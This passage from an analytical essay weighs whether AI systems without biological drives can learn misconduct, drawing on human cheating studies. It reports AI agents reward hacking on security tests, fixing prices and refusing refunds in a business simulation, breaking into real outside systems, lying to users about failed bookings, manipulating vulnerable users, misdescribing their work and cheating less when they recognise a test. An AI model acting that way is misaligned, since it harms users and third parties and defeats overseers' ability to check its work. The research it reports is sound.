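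The change of raters makes the decline look smoother than it was. Teachers gave much lower ratings than mothers did at the same age, and the children's own reports hardly changed between 10 and 13. But the early peak appears even when only the mothers' ratings are used, and other researchers have found it too. *Modeling trajectories of physical aggression from infancy to pre-school age* (2024) places it at about two to three years of age.

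In *Taming Baby Rage*, Tremblay told Scientific American that aggression is "a natural behavior" and that he was surprised people still thought children learn it from the media. He pointed out that children who can't yet speak well have trouble getting people to understand what they want.

This evidence refutes the claim that children must learn to attack others, and it agrees with Bandura's finding that children punched a doll without being shown an example. Consequences may still help determine whether a child keeps hitting. Toddlers evidently hit often enough for a parent or playmate to reward it by giving in, but most children presumably find that hitting brings trouble and that asking works better. They also mature, and *Co-occurring Trajectories of Direct Aggression and Prosocial Behaviors in Childhood* relates the decline in aggression to growing self-control, language and skill at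 resolving conflicts. Ratings by age can't separate the effects of maturing from those of consequences, so Tremblay's finding fits the view that children learn not to attack but doesn't prove it.

The no-drives argument is therefore right that people start out with a tendency toward violence. An innate tendency is less plausible for misconduct that requires an understanding of rules. Toddlers can't falsify a test record or pad an expense claim, because both acts require a good deal of learning. This kind of misconduct is also the most similar to the copied answers in the date program example.

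### The pleasure of offending

Some people break rules because it feels good. Moore and colleagues reviewed 52 papers on positive emotion and antisocial behavior in young people. Six reported no significant link, and none reported that positive emotion went with less antisocial behavior. In a Canadian study of young car thieves, 93% said they stole cars for joyriding, 87% for transportation and 84% for the thrill. More than half had competed to see who could steal the most cars in a night.

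Enjoyment of this kind starts early. In one experiment, 54% of five-year-olds who cheated smiled, grinned or laughed while cheating or afterward. These children had more severe behavior problems between the ages of six and ten than other children.

Stealing a car for the thrill involves the body, even though it doesn't satisfy hunger or relieve fear. One young thief compared the rush of adrenaline to an addiction. Moore and colleagues also describe an evolutionary theory that our ancestors came to enjoy hunting because it fed them, and that this pleasure then extended to attacks on other people. The theory is hard to test, and it explains fistfights better than car theft. Still, a defender of the no-drives argument can fairly say that a machine that feels no excitement would not steal for it.

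The review can't be used to estimate how much misconduct people commit for pleasure, because it included only studies that looked for positive emotion. Many children in those studies reported only unpleasant feelings, and some acted out of boredom or a sense of injustice. The expectation of pleasure may also matter more than the pleasure itself. Adults who take revenge expect to feel better but often feel worse afterward.

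In *Predicting the Thrill*, Smith, Simmons and colleagues (2025) investigated why some young people find crime more exciting than others do. They used data on 1,009 male offenders from the same project that supplied Decrop and McCart's data on excuses. The young men rated how much fun it would be to commit crimes such as fighting, armed robbery and shoplifting. Those with more delinquent friends, more past offenses and more impulsive personalities gave higher ratings for both violent and nonviolent crime. More callous men gave higher ratings only for violent crime. Having suffered or witnessed violence did not predict the ratings once the researchers accounted for the other factors.

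Smith and colleagues suspect that young people learn from their friends that crime is fun. The link between having delinquent friends and finding nonviolent crime thrilling had faded by age 18, when teenagers generally become less open to influence. But the researchers measured friends and thrills at the same time, so boys who already enjoyed crime may instead have looked for friends who enjoyed it too. If Smith and colleagues are right, people partly learn to find crimes such as burglary exciting, even though they inherit the capacity for excitement.

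### Is the wish for attention a biological drive?

Much of the evidence that people learn misconduct is about attention and approval, such as an adult's concern or a friend's laughter. Such misconduct may still involve a biological drive, even though attention isn't food.

The psychologists Roy Baumeister and Mark Leary gave a strong reason to reject that conclusion. They argued in 1995 that people have an inherited need to belong, presumably because our ancestors were more likely to survive in groups. People everywhere form bonds easily, resist breaking them, and suffer physically and mentally without them. Brain imaging fits this view. In 2008, Keise Izuma and colleagues scanned 19 people while they won money in a gambling game and while they read favorable opinions that strangers had supposedly formed of them. Both experiences increased activity in overlapping parts of the striatum, a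 region deep in the brain that helps process reward.

An inherited emotional need is a biological drive just as hunger is. If Baumeister and Leary are right, a child who hits her head to get attention is acting on a biological drive, and so is a teenager who steals to impress his friends. So a case of someone misbehaving for attention doesn't show that misconduct can occur without biological drives.

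The brain scans are weaker evidence than they may seem, because activity in the striatum doesn't show whether a reward satisfies an inherited need or is something people have learned to value. Money activates the striatum too, although people have to learn its value.

But counting belonging as a drive weakens the no-drives argument in another way, because the need for attention doesn't determine how someone tries to get it. Carr and Durand's treatment changed how some children sought attention without removing their wish for it. Biology may explain why those children wanted attention, but they hit because hitting got them attention.

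The same need also moves people to tell jokes, volunteer at hospitals and do honest work that others will admire. Once the list of drives includes belonging, status, curiosity and excitement, almost everything people do comes from a drive, whether it harms or helps others. If having no drives meant having no motive to do harm, it would also mean having no motive to write computer programs, yet language models write them routinely. Someone who believes harm requires drives could reply that training takes the place of drives when a model does useful work. That seems correct, but they would then have to explain why training couldn't also take the place of drives when a model cheats.

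### Why human evidence can't settle the question for AI

Every participant in these studies had biological drives, so the studies cannot show whether a system without them would learn to do harm. They do support the more limited conclusions that hunger, fear or lust need not be the immediate cause of a harmful act, and that the reward that keeps the act going can be almost anything, including a scolding, a laugh or a lottery ticket. The policy-gradient rule shows that a system with no biology could learn to do harm, but only experiments on trained AI systems can show whether this happens and how often.

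Biology also gives people reasons not to do harm, so evidence from people can't show that a machine without drives would be harmless. Empathy makes other people's pain unpleasant to watch, and guilt makes some gains not worth having. Hyde and colleagues describe a study of low-income families in which most children had fewer conduct problems at four than at two, but those who showed little guilt or concern for others had more. If an AI system has no empathy or guilt, it lacks something that restrains most people. Whether models acquire a working substitute from human writing is a separate question.

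Callous children still want things, and they can be angry or bored. An AI system without emotions would lack those motives as well as the restraints. In one study reviewed by Moore and colleagues, young people imprisoned for homicide were interviewed and mostly described either fear, which went with defending themselves, or rage, which came with excitement and a sense of power. A system that felt neither fear nor rage would not kill for those reasons.

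Punishment also affects people and language models differently. Someone who has never been to prison may obey the law for fear of going there. A language model can learn from a penalty during training without fear, but after training, a threat can affect it only if it has learned to take threats into account.

Fatigue can send a burglar home, but it can also lead a nurse to skip a safety check and sign the form anyway. Software that doesn't tire wouldn't skip the check out of fatigue, but it can keep looking for a way around a security barrier long after a person would have given up.

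## Do targets and tests lead people and AI systems to cheat?

Someone who wishes nobody any harm may still have a reason to cheat if their success depends on a number, because a false result counts as much as a real one until somebody checks. Studies of a school system, a bank and student volunteers show that some people do cheat under this kind of pressure. AI systems cheat on tests too, some of them on more than half of the tasks. In 2026, several broke into other organizations' computers while being tested.

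### Teachers, bankers and students

In the 1990s, Chicago's public schools gave pupils a multiple-choice test every year. Teachers usually tested their own classes, so they could change the answer sheets before handing them in. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt searched the results from 1993 to 2000 for two signs of tampering.

One sign of cheating was a class whose scores jumped one year and then stagnated or fell the next, since pupils keep only what they have really learned. The other was a strange pattern of answers. A teacher in a hurry might fill in the same run of answers on many sheets, so that weak pupils get the same hard questions right after missing easy ones. Either sign can appear by chance, but the two appeared together much more often than chance would explain. Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators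 occurred in at least 4 to 5% of classrooms each year. The true figure was probably higher, because this method misses teachers who give hints or extra time.

Cheating also depended on the potential gain. In 1996 the city began to put schools on probation if too few pupils read at the national norm, and to hold back low-scoring pupils in some grades. Cheating then rose sharply in classrooms with low-achieving pupils but not in the others, where the new rules posed little threat. It was rarer in classes with many pupils whose scores didn't count, and in mixed-grade classes, where the teacher had to handle two different tests at once.

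Jacob and Levitt later tested their method in *Catching Cheating Teachers*. In 2002 the school system retested more than 100 classrooms under supervision. Scores fell steeply in the classes the method had marked as suspicious but held up in classes that had made large gains without strange answer patterns, so the method could distinguish cheating teachers from excellent ones.

Wells Fargo, one of the largest banks in the United States, set its branch employees sales goals for accounts, cards and other products. In 2016 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, fined the bank because employees had opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The bank itself identified about 1.5 million deposit accounts and 565,000 credit card applications that customers might not have authorized. In a $3 billion settlement with federal authorities in 2020, the bank admitted that between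 2002 and 2016 it had pressured employees to meet unrealistic goals. Employees had forged signatures and moved customers' money into the new accounts. Some had changed customers' contact details so customers would not find out.

The bank fired about 5,300 people over these practices in five years, so cheating was risky. But employees could also lose their jobs for missing the goals. In charges brought against former executives in 2020, another regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, alleged that the bank had for a time investigated only the most extreme 0.01% of suspicious activity. Most employees who cheated moderately would have had little to fear from such a check.

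The Wells Fargo case can't prove that the sales goals caused the fraud, because no one can know what would have happened without them. An experiment can test this more directly. In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior* (2004), Maurice Schweitzer, Lisa Ordóñez and Bambi Douma had students make words out of jumbled letters over several rounds and then report how many valid words they had found. Some students were told only to do their best. Others had a goal of nine words a round, and some of these also earned money each time they reached it. The students believed nobody could check their reports, but the researchers could match each report with the student's original work.

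Students who had missed a goal were more likely to overstate their results than students who had been told to do their best, even if reaching the goal earned them nothing. They were especially likely to lie when they had fallen just short. Claiming an extra word in an experiment is far less serious than forging a signature at a bank, but the experiment suggests that a target can encourage dishonesty without money or the threat of dismissal.

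Research on dishonesty calls for some caution because parts of it relied on fabricated data. In 2021 the journal PNAS retracted a well-known paper that reported people are more honest when they sign a form at the top instead of the bottom. Journals have since retracted several other papers on dishonesty and related subjects over problems with their data. The Chicago research and the word experiment have not been retracted.

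### From a boat race to security exercises

AI researchers noticed a similar problem in simple systems long before chatbots. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* describes an agent that researchers trained in 2016 to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course but not for finishing. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles to hit them repeatedly. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored about 20% more than human players on average.

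The boat agent's behavior was reward hacking but not misconduct, since it broke no rule and hurt nobody. It is still useful evidence because the agent had learned only from the game, so it could not have copied the trick from human writing, as a language model might.

The best recent measurements come from computer security exercises. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) tested 22 language models from seven companies on 23 "capture the flag" challenges, in which an agent has to break into a deliberately vulnerable program and find a hidden piece of text, the flag. The challenges came from past competitions, so solutions were available online, and the agents could search the web. A program checked only whether the flag was correct.

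Each model attempted each challenge under three sets of instructions:

- The baseline instructions did not mention cheating.
- The standard instructions told the agent to solve the challenge legitimately, and not to search for the solution or read the flag from the files of the test system.
- The severe instructions listed the forbidden acts in more detail, said that the test was monitored, and threatened automatic failure even if the flag was correct.

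The researchers used a language model to check the record of every attempt for cheating. It tended to miss brief violations in long records, so they added a program that searched for telltale commands, and a person decided the cases that were still in doubt.

| | Baseline | Standard | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with any attempt to cheat | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Successes that involved cheating | 37.1% | 14.7% | 5.9% |
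| Tasks solved without cheating | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |

Under the baseline instructions, 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. The only exception, an older DeepSeek model, solved none of the challenges. Earlier audits found cheating in 0.3% to 3.4% of the records examined, but they covered fewer kinds of cheating, and one counted only successful attempts.

The 33.0% is not a rate of misconduct, because no one had told the agents not to look up the answers, and a person who found a search engine among the tools might reasonably use it. The other two figures are better evidence of misconduct, because the agents that cheated there broke an explicit rule. In seven cases under the severe instructions, an agent showed that it knew the rule by referring to it in its written reasoning before breaking it.

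The instructions also changed how the agents cheated. Agents searched the web for solutions in 161 tasks at baseline, but in only 25 under the severe instructions. Attempts to find the flag in the test system did not fall (15 at baseline, 20 under the severe instructions), and seven models tried this only under the severe instructions. A ban may therefore divert some cheating rather than stop it. The severe instructions combined a threat, a claim of monitoring and a longer list of forbidden acts, so the experiment can't show which of these changed the agents' behavior.

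The agents often cheated on tasks they could have done honestly. At baseline, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 of the 23 challenges, but only eight without cheating. Under the standard instructions it passed 20, all of them honestly. In Chicago, by contrast, cheating rose where pupils were likely to fail, and the students in the word experiment lied most when they had just missed the goal. Kouremetis and colleagues found no consistent relationship between how capable a model was and how often it cheated. The agents seem to have looked up answers more as another way to do the task than as a last resort.

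Each model attempted each task only once under each set of instructions. Kouremetis and colleagues calculate that chance could change a model's result by about four tasks out of 23, so small differences between models mean little. The overall drop in cheating is much too large to be due to chance.

Other tests have produced very different rates, so a model, like a person, evidently has no single rate of cheating. According to the same paper, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found reward hacking in 0.7% of attempts on one set of tasks and in more than 30% on a set of research engineering tasks. On programming tasks that could not be passed honestly, stricter instructions reduced cheating from over 85% to as little as 1%. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested five leading models on security tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin,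 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

A teacher who alters answer sheets may keep their job by doing so, but a model that has finished training gains nothing by passing such a test. The agents presumably did what their earlier training had made likely, although these tests can't show which part of that training was responsible.

### What happens when the goal is profit?

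The flag challenges specify what counts as success and, in two of the three versions, what is forbidden. Managers often give employees much vaguer orders. Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School, working with the testing company Andon Labs, studied what AI agents do when their only order is to make money. Harvard's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* describes the experiments.

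Twenty commercial models each ran a simulated vending machine business for a year with the goal of maximizing profit. Each started with $500 and a few chips and sodas, and had to find suppliers, negotiate prices and deal with customers. The researchers neither told the models to behave unethically nor forbade it.

Some agents refused refunds by claiming that a defect was normal product variation, or invented company policies to avoid processing returns. In some runs, four agents competed in the same market and could e-mail each other. Three of them agreed to fix prices and called themselves the Bay Street Triumvirate. The cartel broke up when one member discovered that another was undercutting the agreed price.

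The agents also paid $2 a day to operate, plus a fee for the text they generated, including their reasoning. Their records show that they went from weighing each refund request carefully to dismissing most of them, often without looking at them. The fee affected the agents much as fatigue affects an overworked clerk.

Soltes says the misconduct "was not an accident" because the agents chose it to increase profit. The records of their reasoning support this, at least in that the refusals and the price-fixing served that goal. Such records are an imperfect guide to what produces a model's behavior, but organizing a cartel by e-mail is clearly more than a mistake. The experiment is good evidence that agents can arrive at fraud and collusion without anyone suggesting it. It gives little indication of how common this is, because the article does not say how often each kind of misconduct occurred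 or how many of the 20 models took part.

The agents did not have to worry about losing customers, being investigated by police or damaging their reputation beyond the simulated year, unless the simulation included these risks. A real business would face all of them, and an agent told about them might find honesty more profitable. But its honesty would then depend on profit, so it might still cheat when it was unlikely to be caught.

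### Asking a machine to cheat

The order to maximize profit came from people, and people may give vague orders to avoid saying what they want. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this with a game. Participants saw the results of ten die rolls in private and reported them, earning one cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2 and so on, so they could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they saw. Other researchers have found that people who cheat in this game are also more likely to dodge fares on public transport.

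In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine do it. The researchers gave them one of three ways to instruct the machine:

- Some wrote explicit rules, stating which number the machine should report for each roll.
- Some chose one of three sets of examples to train it on, which were honest, partly dishonest or completely dishonest.
- Some set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

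About 95% of the people who reported for themselves were honest. The share was about 75% with explicit rules, 50% with training examples, and 15% with the dial. A second experiment with 801 people, who could choose whether to use the machine, gave nearly the same results.

The dial let people ask for dishonest reports without stating a lie. Köbis and colleagues think this reduced the discomfort of seeing oneself as a cheat. Some of those who set the dial between the two ends may not have thought of it as cheating, which would support this explanation. Even the people who had to write explicit rules cheated more than those who reported for themselves, which the researchers had not expected.

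When people wrote their instructions in ordinary language instead, they were not significantly more likely to ask a machine to cheat than to ask another person. About a quarter asked for some dishonesty. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* quotes one participant who told the AI to do the right thing, but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". Another, in a version of the experiment about taxes, wrote, "Taxes are theft. Report 0 income."

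Humans and models differed more in how they carried out the instructions. Human helpers often refused to cheat and reported honestly, although they would have earned more by obeying. Three of the four language models complied with 98% of the requests for full cheating, and the fourth, Llama 3.3, with 79%. The models also obeyed requests written for humans, and many humans refused requests written for machines, so the result did not depend on how people write to machines.

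This is direct evidence that people have restraints a machine may lack. Some of the human helpers gave up money rather than lie for a stranger. The models showed no comparable resistance, at least in a game where each lie was worth a few cents. But they were following instructions, and were honest when told to be, so it would be misleading to call them dishonest by inclination.

A reminder that dishonesty violates "principles of fairness and integrity" had limited effect. A specific ban on misreporting the die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions, worked best, but a user who wants the AI system to cheat has no reason to add it. Explicit prohibitions also helped in the security exercises. In both cases, someone has to think of the violation beforehand.

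The models in this experiment, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old, and newer ones may refuse more often. The finding about people will probably hold for longer. Someone who would never write "lie to the customer" may be willing to write "maximize profit", and an AI agent given that goal may then lie to customers, as the vending machine agents did.

### Do newer models cheat less?

Gray Swan, an AI security company, publishes a collection of safety tests called the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Reports in early December 2026 that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than their rivals are based on this collection. Its test of reward hacking puts 20 models through 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios take place in 11 environments, and the agent repeats each variant five times.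 Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of attempts, the lowest rate reported in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a story by the news site TechCrunch. The rate was 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. The highest rates were 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

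Not all recent models have low cheating rates. Gray Swan lists two Google models from November 2026, Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 18.6%. Both cheated much less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but Hydrogen still cheated more than 20 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra.

OpenAI also reports that in its own simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many warnings for more serious misbehavior as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the improvement to changes throughout training, from the text the model first learns from to the grading during reinforcement learning. If that is right, developers can reduce cheating by changing what they train models on and what they reward, as one would expect if models learn to cheat.

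Part of the improvement may come from models recognizing that they are being tested. A researcher who writes as peralice on the web forum LessWrong gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task built to tempt it into cheating, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. That rate fell to 7% when the instructions began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. The same line hardly affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it (peralice, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*).

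This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Across a larger set of tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, so the newer model did better there too. But peralice found that Fable 5.2 had misdescribed some of its solutions, stating numbers that differed from those in its code. At first, peralice mistook these cases for grader errors. A person who behaves better under observation can still behave well, and the same may be true of a model. But a low cheating rate on a test the model recognizes may not show how it behaves at work.

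The results for Opus 5.5 also differ widely, with 4.1% from Gray Swan and about 30% from peralice. Models will cheat more in tests built to tempt them than in tests based on ordinary tasks. The trend toward less cheating in the best models looks real, but no one yet knows how large it is outside tests.

### When the tests reached real systems

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. InternetUA reports that they were looking for the answers to a security test. Kouremetis and colleagues had measured the same kind of cheating, but in this case the answers were on the computers of a company that had not agreed to take part.

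On the same day in August, the UK AI Security Institute and OpenAI disclosed further escapes by AI agents. Constantin (2026) reported in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* that one agent invented false identities to plant malicious software and another broke into a real website. The agents in the British evaluation ran on models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Stokel-Walker in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*.

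*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four incidents in which the company's Claude models attacked real outside systems during security tests. One model, Claude Mythos 5, put a malicious package in a public software repository. Anthropic had told the models that their environment was simulated, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet.

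The false information is an important excuse, as it would be for an employee who broke a window because the boss had said the building was a film set. Yet Anthropic concluded that the models had behaved badly, because they saw signs that the systems were real, gave these too little weight and recklessly carried on with the task. It found no attempt to hide what they had done, but in the separate British case, the agent with false identities was plainly deceiving someone.

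These incidents come close to the kind of harm that the no-drives argument rules out. Nobody had asked the agents to attack these particular victims, and in the Hugging Face case the break-in was a means to a good result, not an accident. But people had told the agents to attack something and had given them the tools to do it. The agents went beyond the limits of an assignment to break into systems; they did not start attacking on their own while doing harmless work.

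Agents also cause trouble in everyday use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts, mostly by users. A language model sorted the reports into overlapping categories. Only 217 (6.0%) concern reward hacking, while 17.2% concern destructive actions, such as deleting data, and 43.4%, the largest category, concern agents that did more than the user wanted. About four in five reports describe no damage or a loss the user could undo, while 121 (3.4%) describe severe harm.

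None of these figures is a rate, because nobody knows how many tasks went well. People post when an agent wipes a database, but not when it works as intended. Reward Hacking in the Wild draws mainly on posts from sites used by programmers, and it labels its entries as reports, not verified events. The collection may also underrepresent reward hacking, since users notice a missing folder at once but may never discover that a passing test was rigged. The entries are best read as examples of what can go wrong.

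### How similar are the cases?

In each case, the score could not tell a real success from a false one. Someone could often have seen the difference, but usually not the person or program that kept the score:

| Case | What was scored | Who could see the violation |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago schools | Pupils' answers | The teacher; later, anyone who compared the answer sheets |
| Wells Fargo | Products sold | Customers who noticed an unknown account; investigators, if they looked |
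| Word experiment | Words the student reported | Nobody, as far as the student knew |
| Boat race | Targets hit | Anyone watching the game |
| Security exercises | A correct flag | Anyone who read the record of the attempt |
| Vending business | Profit | Anyone who read the agents' reasoning and e-mails |

The people mostly tried to hide what they did, but many of the agents left a complete record, including their search for the answer and sometimes a sentence acknowledging the rule. This makes AI cheating easier to detect than human cheating, if somebody reads the records. The record of a single task can run to more than a hundred messages, and none of the four companies in the security study that published security test results reported checking them for cheating.

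Better detection should help, because cheating stops being worthwhile if the grader catches it often enough. But Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that as long as violations earn more reward than obedience, even after penalties, training can favor systems that treat safety rules as obstacles to get around rather than as evidence of what their developers want. More training may then make a system better at escaping the monitor, and a system that can tell safety training from ordinary tasks may learn to follow the rules only during safety training.

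There is little sign in any of these cases that someone wanted to cause harm. A Chicago teacher may have wanted to spare a pupil from repeating a grade, and most of the bankers presumably wanted to keep their jobs. People were still harmed, including customers who paid fees on accounts they had never opened. Misconduct can therefore hurt people even when no one wants to hurt them, so a machine's lack of any wish to do harm is only limited reassurance.

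The people in these cases had biological drives, but the boat agent had none and still learned to collect points in a way its makers did not intend. The language models are a less clear case, because they learned from the writing of people who have drives and sometimes cheat.

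## Does training on human approval teach AI systems to deceive?

A grader can also be a person. Developers may train a model toward whichever of two answers people prefer, or use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give. These ratings measure whether someone liked an answer. People usually like good answers, but they may also like flattering ones, or false ones if they can't tell they are false. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for telling users what they want to hear. In simulations, training on approval has led models to invent facts, lie about failed bookings and encourage drug use. Models in everyday use are often sycophantic too, but training on approval is probably only one of the causes.

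### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic products, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to be persuasive but to stay faithful to the product description, biography, or article.

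For each task, the model wrote two versions of a message. Twenty simulated people, all played by the language model GPT-4o-mini, each read both versions, wrote down their thoughts and picked one. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the version most of the audience picked. In a second form of training, the model also learned to predict the audience's thoughts. Nobody asked for false statements or deliberately rewarded them.

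Training made the messages somewhat more popular. Qwen's posts improved most, beating those of the untrained model 57.5% of the time, while its sales pitches hardly improved at all. El and Zou then had another model, GPT-4o, check messages about roughly 1,000 new products, candidates and articles for five problems. These are the rates before and after the second form of training, with the relative change in brackets:

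| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales pitches | 0.91% → 1.27% (+40%) | 2.28% → 2.60% (+14%) |
| Populist language in campaign statements | 26.69% → 29.87% (+12%) | 23.02% → 24.97% (+8%) |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70% → 7.23% (+27%) | 5.08% → 6.41% (+26%) |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66% → 4.79% (+189%) | 7.78% → 5.53% (−29%) |
| Posts encouraging unsafe acts | 1.60% → 1.86% (+16%) | 0.98% → 1.37% (+40%) |

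El and Zou report that the problems increased in nine of ten cases. Most of the increases look larger in relative terms than in absolute terms. Disinformation in Qwen's posts nearly tripled, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. In Llama's posts, it fell from about 80 to 57.

A message counted as disinformation only if it contained a figure that was not in the source. This caught real errors, such as a post that gave 80 deaths in a bombing when the article had reported at least 78. But it would also count a correct figure that came from elsewhere, and it would miss a false claim without a number. The check for populism was based on phrases such as "take back", which don't break the instruction to be faithful. People who labeled 100 of the messages agreed with GPT-4o on 88. GPT-4o's labels were therefore fairly accurate, but they measured dishonesty only roughly.

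The simulated audience was also a rough substitute for a real one. Some of its members were film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou repeated the experiment with audience members described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misleading pitches and populist language still increased, by 18% and 19% on average. But disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

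El and Zou also showed pairs of Llama's sales pitches to real people. The 38 participants whose answers counted preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%). The simulated customers also preferred it about 56% of the time, so their choices were a good guide to which pitches people like.

This does not show that people rewarded the deception. Training added only about three misleading pitches per thousand, far too few to explain an advantage of six percentage points. Most of the advantage must have come from something else, such as livelier writing. The increase in misleading pitches may even be due to chance, because three runs of the same check on the untrained model gave results from 1.76% to 2.54%.

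The experiment shows that a model can become less truthful when developers train it on what an audience prefers, even if its instructions tell it to stick to the facts. The clearest case is Qwen's posts, which readers saw without the article and so could not check against it. The experiment cannot show how often this would happen with real audiences. El and Zou point out that real users have other sources of information and may punish a model that makes things up.

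### Lying for a thumbs-up

An earlier experiment produced much larger effects because the researchers chose situations in which bad behavior would earn approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with a small Llama model whose developer had already trained it to be safe. They let it talk with simulated users, trained it on the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and repeated this several times in each of four settings:

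- In the therapy setting, users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, and gave a thumbs-up if the chatbot supported it.
- In the booking setting, users asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool always returned an error that the users couldn't see.
- In the advice setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and tended to rate the chatbot higher afterward.
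- In the politics setting, users asked questions that revealed their opinions.

Before training, the model behaved well almost everywhere except in some of the advice conversations. Within a few rounds of training, harmful behavior appeared, and it became more extreme. The model encouraged violence, theft and drug use, left out the risks when it gave advice, and agreed with even the most extreme political views.

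The booking setting is the clearest case of deception. Users tended to give a thumbs-down if the chatbot admitted an error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it instead tried to talk them out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. A real traveler would discover the lie at the airport, after the thumbs-up had already counted.

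Most people would not thank a therapist for encouraging them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment so that only a small share of users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when these users were just 2% of all users, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while it gave the other 98% appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions did not call the vulnerable users gullible.

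Suppose that 2% of users are vulnerable, and that harmful encouragement earns a reward of 1 from them and −1 from anyone else. A chatbot that encouraged everyone would earn 0.02 × 1 − 0.98 × 1 = −0.96 on average, so training would discourage it. But a chatbot can learn to give the same answer more often to some users than to others, based on how they are described. If it encourages only vulnerable users, it earns 1 from each of them and avoids the penalty from everyone else.

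The researchers decided what the simulated users would reward, so the experiment can't show how many real users would do the same. They also call the advice setting unrealistic. But the 2% result means the problem can arise even if most users don't behave this way. Harmful behavior also increased sharply in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one about three times as large as the Llama model.

### Reasons that fit the reward

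Williams and colleagues also had a trained therapy chatbot write out its reasoning before it answered. It had not done this during training, so no reward had directly shaped its reasoning. Yet the chatbot almost always justified the harmful answer, usually by claiming that it was good for the user. To reach that conclusion, it sometimes misread what the user had told it. In some cases, it openly planned to manipulate users for their own supposed benefit. Writing out its reasoning almost never improved its answer.

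The researchers call this motivated reasoning, after the human habit of finding arguments for what one already wants to do. It also resembles the excuses that Bandura called moral disengagement, although the chatbot need not have felt guilty. It may have produced the reasons that usually go with such an answer. The passages show that someone who checked the chatbot's reasoning might find apparent concern for the user next to harmful advice. They don't prove that the chatbot intended to manipulate anyone, because written reasoning is an imperfect guide to why a chatbot gives an answer.

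### Safety measures that backfired

Williams and colleagues tested two safeguards against this behavior. The first was to mix examples of safe behavior into the training data. In the therapy setting, this had little effect, even when those examples made up as much as 75% of the data. But it did improve the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language, so a developer who relied on those tests might conclude that the safeguard had worked. Even without the safeguard, the tests had missed most of the problem, because they did not include the kinds of users who had rewarded the harmful answers.

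The second safeguard used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but the chatbot then more often talked users out of booking, which the filter was less likely to catch. Users still gave honest reports of the error a thumbs-down, so training favored another way to avoid that rating. Unlike functional communication training with children, filtering did not provide an acceptable way to get the same result.

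### The flattering update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. The model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thinks went wrong.

The update introduced a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But together with other changes, it weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company acknowledged that user feedback can favor agreeable answers. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier OpenAI statement, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

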